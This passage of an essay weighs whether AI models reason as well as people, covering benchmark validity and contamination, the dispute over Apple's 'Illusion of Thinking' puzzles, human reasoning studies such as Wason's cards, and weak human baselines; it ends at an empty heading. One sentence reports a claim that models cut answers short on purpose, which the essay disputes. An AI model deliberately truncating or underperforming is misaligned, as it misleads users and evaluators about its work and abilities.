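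The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and another, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it, so the newest models show no improvement on this test. Small differences in score mean little, because a person guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 95 trials out of 100. But luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the models and the human estimate.

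This could mean models judge research badly, or that they judge it differently from the experts and are sometimes right. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences, whereas TasteVal measures what happened when someone ran the experiments. The experts might share a fashionable view that later work will overturn. Researchers could find out by carrying out both proposals in each pair and seeing which was more useful, but that would be expensive and slow. For the same reason, developers can't easily use such judgments as a training signal.

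### Which abilities AI has matched, and against whom

The table gives the best available result for each ability. These results don't establish whether each test measures the ability it is named after, or whether its human group is the right comparison.

| Ability | Test | Best AI result | Human comparison | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Open conjectures, 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician's guidance | Mathematicians since 1859 | Yes, and surpassed |
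| Induction from fixed examples | ARC-AGI-2, December 2026 | 91.25% | Average tester, about 60% | Yes, by a contest entry |
| Induction through exploration | ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | Fewer actions on 96% of levels | Median tester | Yes |
| Abduction from written clues | Detective cases, 2025 | About the top 5% | A group of human solvers | Yes |
| Insight | Japanese riddles, 2025 | GPT-5, within the range for the human average | 126 people, average 52.9% | Roughly |
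| Designing experiments | TasteVal, October 2026 | 2.3 times as efficient | Best of at least two experts per task | Yes |
| Judging research proposals | TASTE, August and November 2026 | 60% agreement with experts | People, estimated at 77% | No |

None of these tests covers choosing a worthwhile problem from scratch or noticing that a question is badly framed, and they barely test the ability to invent a new concept. The ARC Prize team is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test invention and hopes to launch it in early 2027. Earlier versions used puzzles with known answers, which can be marked automatically. The team will need another way to mark truly new ideas, because there is no known answer to check them against.

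## What a test score shows about a machine's reasoning

Premise 3 is about what a machine can do in general, but a test records only what it did on certain tasks. Anyone who infers an ability from a score relies on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A construct is a quality that testers can only infer, such as anxiety or intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, distinguish validity from reliability, the consistency of scores. A spelling test might rank students in the same order every week and still be a poor measure of their logic.

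They also argue that an intelligence test must use tasks new to whoever takes it. Otherwise it measures achievement or expertise, which is how they described most of AI's successes in 2024. The open conjectures that models settled in 2026 meet this requirement better than exam questions, because nobody had an answer for a model to learn.

Beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them on that ability, Melanie Mitchell wrote in a 2024 newsletter that Ananya quotes in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. WinoGrande, for example, is a benchmark for common sense, but test-takers only have to choose which noun a pronoun refers to. A program could do that very well and still not know that a wet dog will make a sofa wet.

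Her objection also applies to low scores. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London describes a test of "superintelligence" on which some newer language models did worse than older ones. The test measures how well a system can compress data into a short rule and predict what comes next. Zenil defends this choice by pointing out that scientific theories also compress observations. That is a good reason to value compression, but it doesn't show that a model with a low score will be bad at science. The same article opens with an account of ChatGPT supplying the main idea for solving a 60-year-old math problem.

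### How a score can mislead

The simplest problem with a test score is that the model may have seen the questions in training. Benchmarks are often posted online, where companies get much of their training text. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known benchmarks. Outsiders can rarely check for this because companies seldom publish their training data, but they can look for indirect signs. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared results on two editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. The models may have seen the older questions in training, or the 2025 questions may have suited people better.

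A model can also find a shortcut that its testers overlooked. Suppose a tree has crashed through a roof, and the owner needs to get "it" repaired. A model could correctly choose the roof without using common sense, because text about repairing roofs is far more common than text about repairing trees. In a 2021 study that Ananya describes, researchers altered such questions until they made no sense. A model called RoBERTa still chose the original answer at least 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so it must have been relying on something other than the questions' meaning.

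Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. Another team asked models whether one sentence follows from another, then took the questions each model got right and rephrased them without changing the meaning. Models changed up to 58 per cent of their answers on sentences from outside their training data. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice test also changed scores. These results come from models of 2024 or earlier, so they illustrate the fault but are weak evidence of how common it is now.

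Testers can change a task's rules to distinguish a general skill from a habit learned on the familiar version. Researchers asked GPT-4 to add 27 and 62 in base nine, where the answer is 100. It did better than chance at such sums but much worse than in base ten. It had learned something about addition, though less than its base-ten scores suggested.

A test score measures a model together with the software around it. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 in two setups. Both scores are valid, but each measures the model with different software.

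### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues, who worked at Apple, wanted a test that avoided leaks and let them raise the difficulty gradually. In June 2025 they published results from four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 10 disks need 1,023.
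- In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

A program checked every move. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the puzzle and the model, both kinds scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

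Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving such puzzles. They later dropped these cases but noted that models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

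Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 is enough for 12 disks but not 13. This is a fair objection to the largest puzzles, and the revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks. However, the models started to fail at seven or eight disks. An eight-disk solution has 255 moves, and the first illegal or mistaken move typically came at around the 40th. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short on purpose, and one wrote that it would stop to avoid making the list too long. Stopping on purpose can explain an unfinished list, but not a wrong move early in it.

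A third explanation is that small errors add up over many steps. If the errors are independent, a model that gets 99.99 per cent of tokens right has about a 37 per cent chance of getting all of 10,000 tokens right. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the collapse remained when they removed the randomness from the model's choice of tokens. This answer is weak because a model that always picks its most likely token can still pick a wrong one.

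*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests the idea more directly. The task always has ten disks, with shuffled labels so a memorised solution doesn't help, and only the number of moves the model must list varies. As that number rose, accuracy fell along the curve that accumulating random errors would produce, which the paper treats as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

A fixed error rate can't explain all of Apple's results, though. A first mistake at around move 40 suggests an error about once in 40 moves. A model with that error rate would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. Each move must have become harder to get right as the number of disks grew.

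Lawsen's last argument was that several models could write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. He had run too few trials for firm statistics, but the result is easy to believe because programming courses have used this exercise for decades. That also makes it poor evidence of reasoning, since a model could have memorized the program.

### What later experiments left standing

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time so that the model would not run out of room for its answer, but it still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together struggled with four or more disks, often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

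The results for River Crossing were very different. Given only solvable versions, the model solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, without anyone leaving their partner. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings but almost no thought. This routine is impossible with a three-person boat, and the few solutions that exist are hard to find. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning it needs.

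Other experiments looked for the source of the mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) finds that models in the Tower of Hanoi mainly chose the wrong move, whereas in Checkers Jumping they mainly recorded the new position wrongly after choosing a move. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model play Hanoi through an interface that showed it the position after every move, but this did not delay the collapse. Their result fits the *LEAD* finding, because help with record-keeping would do little for a model that struggled mainly to choose moves.

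Better software around the model removed the collapse. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the software split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves and had copies of a model vote on each one. The system completed more than a million moves without a mistake. Newer models also make fewer errors without such software. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests models on long chains of equivalences. At the largest problem size, DeepSeek-R1, from the generation that Apple tested, made errors about 3.4 per cent of the time, and two newer reasoning models about 1 per cent.

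So reasoning models of 2025 did collapse when they had to write out every move unaided. They could not reliably carry out a simple procedure for a few hundred steps, even with instructions. But voting was enough to overcome this failure, so the evidence doesn't support the suggestion of a fundamental barrier. It also doesn't show that people reason better, because Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people on the puzzles, and people also make mistakes in long, repetitive tasks.

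### What "reasoning" benchmarks require

Apple's puzzles became longer much faster than they became harder to think about. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a way to separate length from reasoning. Its method, ADeLe, rates each question from 0 upwards on 18 scales, covering several kinds of reasoning and knowledge as well as features such as length and unfamiliarity. The ADeLe collection has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

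A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the level that the question requires, a is the model's ability and k sets how steeply success falls. If a is 3 and k is 2, the model succeeds on 98 per cent of questions at level 1, half of those at level 3 and 2 per cent of those at level 5. Someone who tested it only at level 1 might announce that it can reason, and someone who tested it only at level 5 might announce that it can't.

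Zhou and colleagues find that this has happened. They rated a dozen benchmarks that researchers have used as evidence for or against reasoning in language models, including these:

| Benchmark | Usual reasoning level | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, elementary word problems | About 1 | Very little |
| MATH500, competition problems | 2 to 3 | Some formal mathematics |
| GPQA, graduate science questions | About 3 | Expert knowledge |
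| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, mixed tasks | 3 to 4 | Length and unfamiliarity |
| OlymMATH, hard set | Mostly 4 | Formal mathematics |
| USAMO 2025, olympiad proofs | 4 to 5 | Formal mathematics, length and unfamiliarity |

Some researchers said that models could reason because they scored well on easy sets, and others denied it because models scored poorly on olympiad problems. One small model from the DeepSeek family scored 61.8 per cent on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13.3 per cent on the hard half. Companies often cite Diamond, a harder version of GPQA, as a test of reasoning, but it requires more knowledge than the original and, if anything, slightly less reasoning. As Apple's four puzzles grow, their length increases much more than their reasoning level, which stays at about 2 to 4.

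Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study, reports that the ratings predict with about 88 per cent accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on a new question. This is a useful check on validity, because ratings unrelated to the models' abilities would not predict their success. The predictions are weaker on unfamiliar material. On one standard measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average over 15 models falls from 0.84 on familiar kinds of question to 0.75 in the hardest test.

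GPT-4o, one of the models in the study, also rated the questions, following written rules. Human raters mostly agreed with it, so the ratings probably weren't careless. But their agreement can't show that a question rated 5 is hard for a machine in the same way it is for a person.

### When one test measures two different things

A fair comparison between people and machines requires measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same ability, on the same scale, in both groups. In symbols, for every possible score x and every level of ability θ,

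P(score = x | θ, person) = P(score = x | θ, machine)

This requires that a person and a machine of equal ability have the same chance of each score, but the groups can differ in ability overall.

Repeating digits backwards is one task that breaks the condition. Psychologists use short lists of digits to measure working memory, and almost nobody can reverse a list of 40. A simple program can do it perfectly with one instruction, but nobody would conclude that the program has a better working memory in the sense that helps a person follow an argument.

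In Checkers Jumping, a person with a board moves one piece and leaves the rest alone, but a language model has to write out the whole row again. *LEAD* reports that most of the model's mistakes came from miscopying long runs of same-coloured pieces. The paper suggests numbering the pieces, which would not change the logic of the puzzle. If scores then rose, the old scores must have partly measured copying.

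Tests that psychologists have validated on people can fail to measure reasoning in machines. Latif, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can OpenAI o1 outperform humans in higher-order cognitive thinking?*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview several such tests and compared the results with human scores from earlier studies. In one test, participants explain why Lake Urmia in Iran shrank and earn points for the number of variables, causal links and feedback loops they mention. The model averaged 46.1 and people averaged 20.1. Among students who write about the same amount, naming more links may well indicate better understanding. But a model can write at length without getting tired or bored, so its score may partly reflect how much it wrote.

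Latif and colleagues' instruments also include a questionnaire on computational thinking, in which people rate how far they agree with 29 statements about themselves. A student can draw on years of experience of her own habits, which a model doesn't have, so we can't assume that the same rating means the same thing for both.

Statisticians can look for such problems by matching people and machines on their total scores and checking whether particular questions are still much easier for one group. This method finds individual questions that favor one group but misses a bias that affects all questions equally. If a test gave points for length on every answer, the machine would look better on every question, and no single question would stand out.

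### Is there one general ability?

Psychologists use factor analysis to study why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They use it to identify a small number of hidden variables that could account for the correlations among many scores. In people's scores, they reliably find a general factor that explains a large share of the differences between people. If models had a general factor too, a high score on a single test would be better evidence of a model's other abilities.

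Zhou and colleagues describe two earlier studies of language models with conflicting results. One, led by Burnell, found three factors, which its researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The other, led by Ilić, found a single general factor.

Both results depend on which models the researchers include. A sample ranging from tiny models to huge ones will almost certainly show a strong general factor, because more training improves nearly everything. That factor would mostly reflect size, much as shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a sample of children aged 4 to 16. A sample of equally large models with different training might show several factors.

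Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks, just as it can miss one that every person shares. So finding one factor in people and one in models wouldn't show that they are the same ability.

### The look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect test has a limit. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It would seem as intelligent as the people who wrote the replies, but it would only be looking up replies.

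In February 2026, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin argued against a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues. They had argued that current AI is generally intelligent, partly on the grounds that we judge other people by their behaviour without looking inside their heads. Maudlin replied that we also know that other people have human brains and aren't secretly using a phone. Likewise, a quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but not if we know that many people have worked hard to make convincing fakes.

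One reply is that nobody could build the table. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁹⁰ strings of 30 words. Even if only one in a billion made sense as a question, the table would need 10⁸¹ entries, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but thinks it misses the point, because an imaginary machine is enough to show that good answers and intelligence are different things. He is right, because the size of the table is irrelevant to the question of what the word "intelligence" means.

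However, size matters a great deal when drawing conclusions about a real machine. A language model has perhaps trillions of adjustable numbers, far too few to store a separate reply to every question it can answer, so it must use the same machinery for many different questions. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system that gives mostly good answers can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

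The other reply is that a table can't answer new problems, because somebody has to fill it in. Nobody had a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to enter before October 2026. A defender of Block can answer that an imaginary table could contain every proof, including undiscovered ones. That works for a thought experiment, but no real company could have made such a table.

OpenAI's model must have had some efficient way of telling promising steps from useless ones, because the problems it solved in October were new and it used only about three hours' worth of computing for each result. The novelty of the problems rules out a stored answer but not blind search. A program could print every possible string of symbols in order of length, have Lean check each one, and eventually find a proof of anything provable in Lean. But with 30 symbols, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷⁰ strings of just 1,000 characters,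 and the shortened Riemann proof has about 76,000 lines, so three hours of computing would not be enough to try every string.

The replies are much weaker for ordinary benchmarks. A table of only 500 entries can answer a test with 500 fixed questions, and a model trained on the answers may contain something like that table. Maudlin's advice to consider where an answer came from is therefore most useful for old, public tests and least useful for problems that nobody had solved.

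He also sets a stronger requirement. He attributes intelligence only to things that produce their answers in a way appropriately similar to ours, though he admits we don't yet know how we produce ours. That makes his standard hard to apply to a machine that solves new problems with little computation. Such a machine relies on neither memory nor brute force, but nobody can measure how similar its method is to ours, because neuroscientists haven't yet described ours.

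## How well people reason, and how that is measured

To judge whether a machine reasons as well as a person, we need to know how well people reason. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, because the same people often fail a problem worded one way but solve it when it is reworded. Human scores can therefore be as hard to interpret as a machine's.

### Wason's four cards

In the 1960s the British psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that has led to hundreds of experiments. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone proposes the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

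The answer is A and 7. A rule "if P, then Q" is false only when P occurs without Q, which here means a vowel paired with an odd number.

| Card | Could it break the rule? |
|---|---|
| A | Yes, if the other side has an odd number |
| K | No, because the rule covers only vowels |
| 4 | No, because the rule allows both vowels and consonants here |
| 7 | Yes, if the other side has a vowel |

*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that only five of the first 128 students to whom Wason gave the puzzle solved it. Another 46 per cent chose A and 4, and 33 per cent chose A alone. Some students turned over the 7, found an A on the back and still maintained that they hadn't needed to turn it, which is hard to explain as carelessness. Training helps, but mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians still scored below 50 per cent in an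 experiment described in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024).

People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Each of the four cards shows a person's drink or age: beer, soda, 25 and 16. Most people see that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Nautilus reports that 75 per cent of people solved a version of this puzzle in a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox.

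Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments:

| Type of rule | Experiments | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday, such as destinations and means of transport | 44 | 29% |
| Deontic, about what people must or may do | 80 | 64% |

These percentages overstate how many people succeed, because they include only people who gave one of the four standard answers. In one experiment with an abstract version of the task, 20 of 351 people chose exactly the right cards, which is 6 per cent of everyone but 9 per cent of those who gave a standard answer.

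The drinking puzzle also changes the task. Ragni and colleagues note that people are looking for someone who may have broken a rule, whereas in the abstract version they are testing whether a rule is true. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the law but doesn't make the law false. So the higher score on the drinking puzzle doesn't show that people can do the abstract task once it has a familiar setting.

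Some evolutionary psychologists think people evolved an ability to detect cheats. *A cheater-detection module?* calls this interpretation dubious. People also do better with the rule that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled, an example from *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026). A nurse without gloves is taking a risk, not cheating anyone, so detecting cheats can't be the whole explanation. Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories of the task and call that number embarrassing for their field.

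One theory is that people pick the cards the rule mentions. Researchers have tested this by adding a "not" to the rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it does *not* have an even number on the other. The 4 could now break the rule, so the correct cards are A and 4. Abe and colleagues report that people still tend to pick the cards the rule mentions, which in this version is the right answer. So someone can solve this version with the same poor strategy that would make them fail the original.

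### Is there one ability behind these puzzles?

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked which is more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 80 to 90 per cent of people chose the second, which cannot be right. If B means that Linda is a bank teller and F that she is an active feminist, then

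P(B and F) = P(B) × P(F given B) ≤ P(B)

because no probability is greater than 1. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. It is easier to avoid when people picture 200 women like Linda. If 10 of them are bank tellers and 8 of those are feminists, there are plainly more bank tellers than feminist bank tellers. Bruckmaier and colleagues describe an experiment in which the error rate fell from 78 to 42 per cent when people estimated probabilities instead of ranking the statements.

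They also gave a set of famous puzzles to 2,643 school students in Luxembourg, mostly aged about 16:

| Puzzle | Solved it |
|---|---|
| Wason's cards with letters and numbers | 14% |
| Wason's cards with letters and postage stamps | 29% |
| Linda | 16% |
| What a positive HIV test means, in percentages | 2% |
| The same HIV question, in numbers of people | 10–11% |

Students who solved one puzzle showed little tendency to solve the others, which suggests that the puzzles don't all depend on a single ability. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people who do well on one question also do well on the others, was 0.82 for the study's mathematics test. It was only 0.21 for the puzzles, and about zero for the puzzles in their original wording.

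This doesn't refute the general factor that psychologists find in other mental tests, because there were few puzzles, and when hardly anyone solves a puzzle, lucky guesses make up much of the success. But it does mean that a researcher can't measure people's reasoning ability with just one of these puzzles. Mathematical ability also helped students more when the wording was easier to understand. Their mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.11 with success on the abstract cards and 0.30 with success on the stamp version.

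### Piaget's last stage

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children begin to reach a final stage of thinking, formal operations, at about 11 or 12. At this stage they can reason systematically about possibilities. In one of his tasks, a child gets strings of different lengths and several weights, and has to find out what makes a pendulum swing faster. Only the length of the string makes a real difference. To find this out, the child has to change the length and the weight one at a time, because changing both together wouldn't show which one affected the swing.

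Many adults don't reason this way when psychologists test them. In 1977 Deanna Kuhn and colleagues reported that only about 30 per cent of the adults in their study had fully reached the stage. Two years later, Noel Capon and Kuhn asked 50 women in a supermarket which of two sizes of garlic powder was the better buy, and most didn't compare the ratios of price to quantity.

Piaget suggested in 1972 that nearly everyone reaches formal operations, but perhaps only in their own line of work. A mechanic might isolate the cause of an engine fault but fail to work out what determines how fast a pendulum swings. If he was right, standard tests underestimate people's reasoning. But his suggestion is hard to test, because a defender can always say that a person who failed one task would have succeeded at a more familiar one.

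### Tests of critical thinking

Tests of critical thinking include tasks such as judging whether a conclusion follows, finding a hidden assumption and rating the strength of an argument. The scores correlate with general intelligence, so researchers want to know what else the tests measure.

In 2017 Heather Butler and colleagues gave 244 people a critical-thinking test, an intelligence test and a questionnaire about bad events in their lives, many of them avoidable. Critical-thinking scores predicted the number of bad events better than intelligence scores did, and adding them to intelligence scores improved the prediction. This suggests that critical-thinking tests measure something useful beyond intelligence. However, people reported their own misfortunes, and the study can't show that better thinking prevents misfortunes.

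Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that intelligence has little to do with myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports one's own opinion. A clever person may be able to find flaws in arguments but look for them only in arguments she dislikes.

Scores also depend on effort. In a 2012 study, Ou Lydia Liu and colleagues gave college students a test of general academic skills, including critical thinking. They told some students, chosen at random, that only researchers would use the scores, and told others that their teachers or future employers might see them. The groups' scores differed by up to 0.68 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 75 per cent of a less motivated group. A machine that outscores people who had little reason to try may not outscore the same people when they care about the result.

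### Irrational people or misleading tests?

Tversky and Kahneman attributed many reasoning errors to mental shortcuts, such as judging how probable something is by how typical it seems. Many readers concluded that people are irrational, but the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show this. He said our standards of good reasoning ultimately come from people's own considered intuitions, so ordinary people must have the underlying ability to reason well. Their errors, in his view, must come from slips, illusions or ignorance of special techniques.

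Cohen's argument is weak because people can accept a standard and still usually fail to meet it. Most people agree, once someone shows them the 200 women, that a feminist bank teller is still a bank teller, but they may not have found that answer themselves. His argument would also excuse any failure, so we can't use it to judge how well anyone reasons.

A more modest defence is that people sometimes answer a different question from the one the psychologist intended. Fiedler and Elqayam, in *Pragmatics*, argue that some problems, such as Wason's cards, have more than one correct solution because people can reasonably interpret them in different ways. In conversation, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you ten pounds" usually implies that you won't get the money otherwise. Someone who reads Wason's rule like this will think that even numbers must also go with vowels. Any of the four cards could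 then break the rule, so that person should turn over all four. But only 19 of the 351 people in the experiment mentioned above did so, which suggests that this misreading explains few of the errors.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that people treat the cards as a sample from a larger world. Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 ate oysters and 30 people are ill, and you want to know whether the oysters made everyone who ate them ill. If they did, 20 of the 30 ill people ate oysters. If they made only half of the eaters ill, 10 of the 30 ate them. Asking a few ill people what they ate will help you tell these cases apart. Asking healthy people is nearly useless, because even in the second case only 10 of the 970 ate oysters. The ill people correspond to the 4, which is the card that people wrongly choose, and the healthy people to the 7. Choosing the 4 may therefore be a sensible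 habit from ordinary life, although it is still a mistake in a puzzle about only four cards.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that people evolved to reason mainly so that they could persuade others and judge others' arguments. If so, testing people alone misses what they do best. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 per cent of students working alone solved an abstract version of Wason's puzzle, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. This wasn't only because groups were more likely to include someone who already knew the answer. If each student has a 9 per cent chance of solving the puzzle, the chance that a group of six includes at least one solver is

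1 − 0.91⁶ ≈ 0.43

so some groups must have found the answer through discussion. Mercier and Sperber's theory fits this well, though discussion could also help for other reasons, such as making people take longer.

Both sides are partly right. Many reasoning failures depend on how the problem is worded, how motivated people are, or whether they work alone, but some people still get Wason's puzzle wrong after seeing the card that refutes their answer.

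### Language models and human errors

In psychology, "content effects" are differences in how well people reason about problems with the same logic but different subject matter. For example, many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The argument is invalid, but they accept it because its conclusion is true. The same reasoning would show that mice are insects, because all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen. In one classic study, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

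Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models from 2022 to 2024, such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Models and people both judged arguments more accurately when believable conclusions followed logically and unbelievable ones did not, and both did better on Wason's puzzle with realistic rules. Both had to choose exactly two of the puzzle's four cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. People overall did not do reliably better than chance, and the larger models generally beat them. Only the slowest 15 per cent of people, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance, and only on realistic rules.

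The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text. Or they may have learned for themselves that believable statements are usually true, a rule that works for most text but misleads them on logic puzzles. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

By late 2025 the best models showed almost none of this effect on simple arguments like the one about roses. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 such arguments and compared each model's accuracy when logic and belief agreed with its accuracy when they conflicted. The gap was 46.9 percentage points for a small Llama model but only 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged 99.6 per cent of the arguments correctly.

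Some models still made errors on Wason's puzzle. Abe and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 160 versions of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved every version about what people must do but only 70 per cent of those about plain facts. People show a similar gap, but most are much less accurate overall. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of December 2026.

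Other experiments found differences between how models and people reason. If a car won't start, the cause might be a flat battery or an empty tank, and learning that the tank is empty makes a flat battery less likely. People usually adjust too little for this. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) finds that most models adjust more strongly than people and seldom make another common human error, treating unrelated causes as if they tended to occur together.

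Longer reasoning doesn't always help. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail. Models that reasoned more were no less sensitive to these details. The models clearly shared only one of six human biases, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. For four of the others, their answers tended to move in the opposite direction to people's. However, GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens of reasoning per question even when the limit was 8,192, so the study hardly tested how it would answer after long reasoning.

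Results also vary greatly between companies' models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026) measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, in AI agents that search for information. The effect was 42 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the study detected none in Claude Opus 5. Because the differences are this large, asking whether "AI" shares human biases makes little sense without naming a model.

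### The quality of human baselines

AI researchers often have weak evidence about the people they compare models with. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in AI research. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults that such reviews have found, including samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

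Uncertainty matters because a small sample can make a difference look real when it isn't. Suppose 20 people average 60 per cent on a test, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average for the whole group they represent could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 69 per cent, so a model that scores 66 hasn't clearly beaten that group. (Which group researchers should sample is a separate problem, covered in the next section.)

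Testing conditions can also differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people may get instructions and practice questions while a model gets neither. In Lampinen and colleagues' version of Wason's puzzle, people could click on a card and then change their minds, but models had to name both cards at once. The comparison can instead favor models if the people are bored and unmotivated.

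McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. They observe that companies sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Under the standard, companies would have to say who the people were, how they recruited them, how they got them to do their best and how the human test differed from the model's. These details would let readers notice when a human baseline was poor.

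Even a large and careful sample is little use if the answer key is wrong. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, asked 117 people to answer questions from nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, moral judgment and other people's beliefs. The participants' answers matched the official ones 69.7 per cent of the time on average. When they judged whether a remark was supportive, the figure was 45 per cent, which is worse than guessing. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is officially unsupportive, but participants rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

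A model that always gave the official answers would score 100 per cent on that benchmark and seem far better than people at recognising support, even though it would often disagree with the people who might need that support. On questions with a correct answer, such as what a character in a story would believe, people who disagree with the official answer may instead be mistaken. Ying and colleagues therefore distinguish human-level performance, getting as many answers right as people do, from human-like performance, which includes making similar errors and being unsure about the same things. Gemini 2.5 Flash's near-perfect logic is better than human level and therefore not very human-like.

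### The charge of a double standard

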